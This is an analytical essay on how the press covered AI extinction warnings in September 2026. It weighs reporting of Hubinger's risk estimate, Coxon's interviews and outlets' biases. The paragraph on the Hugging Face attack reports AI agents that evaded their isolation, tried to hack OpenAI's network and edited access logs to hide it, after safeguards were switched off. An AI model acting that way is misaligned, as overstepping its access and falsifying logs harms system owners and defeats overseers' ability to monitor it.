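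According to the Fox News column, ABC's evening news gave the right period for the figure but attributed it to "a former AI researcher". Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. The mistake probably made little difference to how frightening the report was, but it hid the important fact that the warning came from someone Anthropic was paying to make its technology safer, not from someone who had resigned and then criticized the company.

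ABC also reported a 10 percent chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which should be higher than the chance that it does so. Hubinger's own wording was ambiguous in the same way, although most readers took him to mean the chance that AI would kill everyone. A reporter could have asked him which he meant.

Hubinger might also have been able to explain how he reached his estimate. Ball thinks the number had no basis, but nobody asked Hubinger for his reasons, so their absence from the coverage isn't evidence that he had none. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* goes further and calls the risk unquantifiable, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2024. If the risk can't be quantified, reporters should have presented the figure as a measure of how worried Hubinger was, not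 of the danger.

The Irish Times handled other forecasts better. It reported that one group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent, and that participants in another study put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38 percent. The two figures refer to different events and dates, so comparing them exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. But readers could at least see that 10 percent was one estimate among many. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that such predictions are guesses and that people's wishes influence them.

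### The missing steps between a break-in and extinction

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other examples. In other appearances, Coxon mentioned hacking, persuasion and biological weapons, and asked viewers to imagine a million drones suddenly switching on around the world. These are possible weapons, but he would also need to explain how an AI could get control of them and why people couldn't stop it.

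Some journalists did ask how AI could wipe out humanity. NPR's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026), broadcast on 15 September, discussed whether it could and, if so, how. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* suggested this could happen through autonomous weapons, or through AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to design, but argued that people would be responsible in both cases. So Ball's criticism applies to particular interviews and not to the press as a whole.

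Reporters also disagreed about what the Hugging Face attack showed. In the reposted question-and-answer article, one reporter said the agents were doing what they had been told to do, which was to pass a test. That is true of their goal. But HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* describes agents that got around their isolation, tried to hack OpenAI's own network and edited access logs to hide their behaviour, none of which OpenAI had asked them to do.

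The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives another reason for calm. Ball reports her saying that OpenAI's engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet, and that they could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention, which they were not. The attack is therefore evidence that security was poor and that agents will exploit poor security, and a report that mentions only one of these is misleading.

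### Five reports compared

The table shows how well five reports and comment pieces about the September warnings meet the standard. "Partly" means a report gives some of the information. Break-ins by AI agents don't count as present harms here.

| Report | Source of each probability | How extinction could happen | Dissenting expert | Present harms | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salon | No probability given | Partly: mentions bioweapons and hacking | No | No | Partly: identifies OpenAI's top lobbyist |
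| Outlook India | No probability given | No | No | Partly: refers to "more immediate risks" | No |
| HotHardware | No probability given | Partly: AI takes control of the internet | No | No | No |
| Science and Culture Today | Partly: exact words but no name | No | Yes: Marcus | Partly: one phrase in a quotation | Yes |
| Big Technology | Partly: "AI lab employees" | Partly: AI removes people as an obstacle | No | No | Yes |

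Five hand-picked articles can illustrate the checks but can't measure the coverage as a whole. The first three are news reports about Trump's dismissal of the warnings, and the other two are opinion pieces, whose writers have more freedom to discuss motives.

None of the three news reports repeated the 10 percent figure. Their shared weakness is that they contrasted technology executives with a president who called the whole subject a hoax, without quoting an expert who has specific objections, such as Woodward or Heidy Khlaaf. A reader could easily conclude that scepticism about extinction risk is a matter of party loyalty.

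### Testing the reasons

The missing explanation of Hubinger's estimate is a useful omission to test because many outlets reported the number and Ball complained publicly that nobody had asked about it.

Limited space and time explain some of the problems in the coverage. ABC compressed the warning into half a sentence before turning to Trump's response, and someone writing that sentence could easily confuse two Anthropic researchers who had posted a day apart. These limits are a weaker excuse in a long interview, because asking how someone reached a number takes only a few seconds.

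Ignorance is also a plausible explanation. The Fox News column reposted by Formosa Deportiva admits that journalists covering AI have little idea how serious the threat is, and asks how reporters who cover everything from politics to war are supposed to know when the technology industry can't agree. A reporter who doesn't know that researchers dispute estimates of the threat may not think to question one.

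Some journalists left out extinction scenarios on principle. The technology journalist Charlie Warzel told Straight Arrow that a healthy press needs to focus on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals. An editor following that rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face and give little space to Hubinger. To apply the rule consistently, the editor would also have to ignore companies' promises about the future.

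Ball offers a comparison with Hubinger's estimate, a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Both are extreme claims about the next ten years from people in the industry, so a broadcaster's treatment of them could reveal bias. Challenging only the hopeful one would suggest a bias towards doom, while accepting both without question would be deference to AI companies.

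Political bias may have affected the coverage too. The National Memo reports that right-wing media followed Trump in dismissing the warnings. In the articles from 2022 to 2024 that Allaham and colleagues studied, right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-biased ones. A change after 14 September would be strong evidence that some outlets followed the president, but testing this would require comparing the same programmes before and after his posts. Fox News interviewed Coxon and published columns that differed in tone, so one host's remarks can't represent the network.

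Accusations of strategic messaging mainly concern the people who gave the warnings. Epelboin (2026) suggests in *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?* that Coxon's alert may have been part of a campaign to influence regulation and protect closed American models from Chinese open-source ones. Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that the industry spreads such fears for profit. Neither published an internal message showing such a strategy, and Anthropic's own people did not all say the same thing about the risk. Hubinger put it above 10 percent, while Amodei told CNN that the chance of things going wrong was not that high.

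Big Technology replies that the warnings make terrible marketing, because a pause in development would cost the companies revenue and endanger their stock market listings. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing supports this. But the delay doesn't rule out the other motive critics suspect, getting regulations that would preserve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead over competitors.

Coxon's interviews can be used for a small version of the audience test. He told Fox News that nobody knows how to control very intelligent AI systems, and told MS NOW, whose audience is more liberal, that it could be "lights out" for humanity. His main warning was much the same on both channels. On Fox he also praised Trump as a dealmaker and agreed with him that predictions of climate disaster were overblown. Bode takes this as a sign that Coxon is unreliable, but Coxon may have meant what he said, or may have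 wanted to win over viewers who trusted Trump.

The checks also apply to reporters' interests. Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) alleges that two of the three writers of TIME's October cover story were affiliated with the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms, and that TIME didn't tell its readers. The article relies on a post on X that also says a single donor controls Tarbell, although the center has several donors. If the affiliation was current and TIME didn't disclose it, that was a real omission, like the one NBC corrected in 2025. The article concedes that such links don't make concerns about AI unfounded.

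### What changed after September

ABC and the Irish Times don't appear to have corrected their versions of Hubinger's estimate, but other journalists returned to the story. In an article that Moskovsky Komsomolets summarised on 10 October, the Guardian put six claims about AI to outside experts. The article attributed the estimate to Hubinger, gave the right period, and mentioned a biological weapon or a financial collapse as possible causes of disaster. It also included Khlaaf's objection that such claims can't be tested, and quoted a source familiar with Anthropic's thinking who conceded that the exact odds were probably unknowable.

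That article included much of what critics had found missing, but it was published a month after Hubinger's post. Someone who followed the news only in the week of 14 September would not have seen it.

By December the warnings had become more specific. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* describes fears that AI could soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments. It also describes an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies urged organizations to adopt stronger methods. The columnist remained unconvinced that superintelligent AI would wipe out life on Earth but took the threat to encryption seriously. Reporters can check a warning like this with cryptographers, and readers can ask whether their bank has acted on it.

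### What one month of news can establish

Zeteo published Marx's sceptical essay alongside one by Soares arguing that the threat is real, which disproves the claim that every outlet silenced one side. But examples like this can't show how common such balance was, and nobody outside a newsroom can tell from a broadcast why an editor cut a question.

The September coverage began so suddenly that it could still help settle whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Suppose a newspaper published 200 articles about AI in the four weeks before Coxon's post, 40 of them on fraud or discrimination, and 500 in the next four weeks, 45 of them on those subjects. Their share fell from 20 to 9 percent, but the newspaper covered them slightly more often, so the coverage of extinction did not displace them. If the number had fallen from 40 to 20, displacement would be much more likely.

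Even then, Coxon's warning about extinction might not be the cause. OpenAI launched Astra five days before Coxon resigned, further break-ins by AI agents came to light, and American newspapers were preparing for the November elections. A researcher would need to check whether coverage of fraud and discrimination unrelated to AI fell in the same weeks. If it fell just as much, the elections would be a more likely explanation than the warning.
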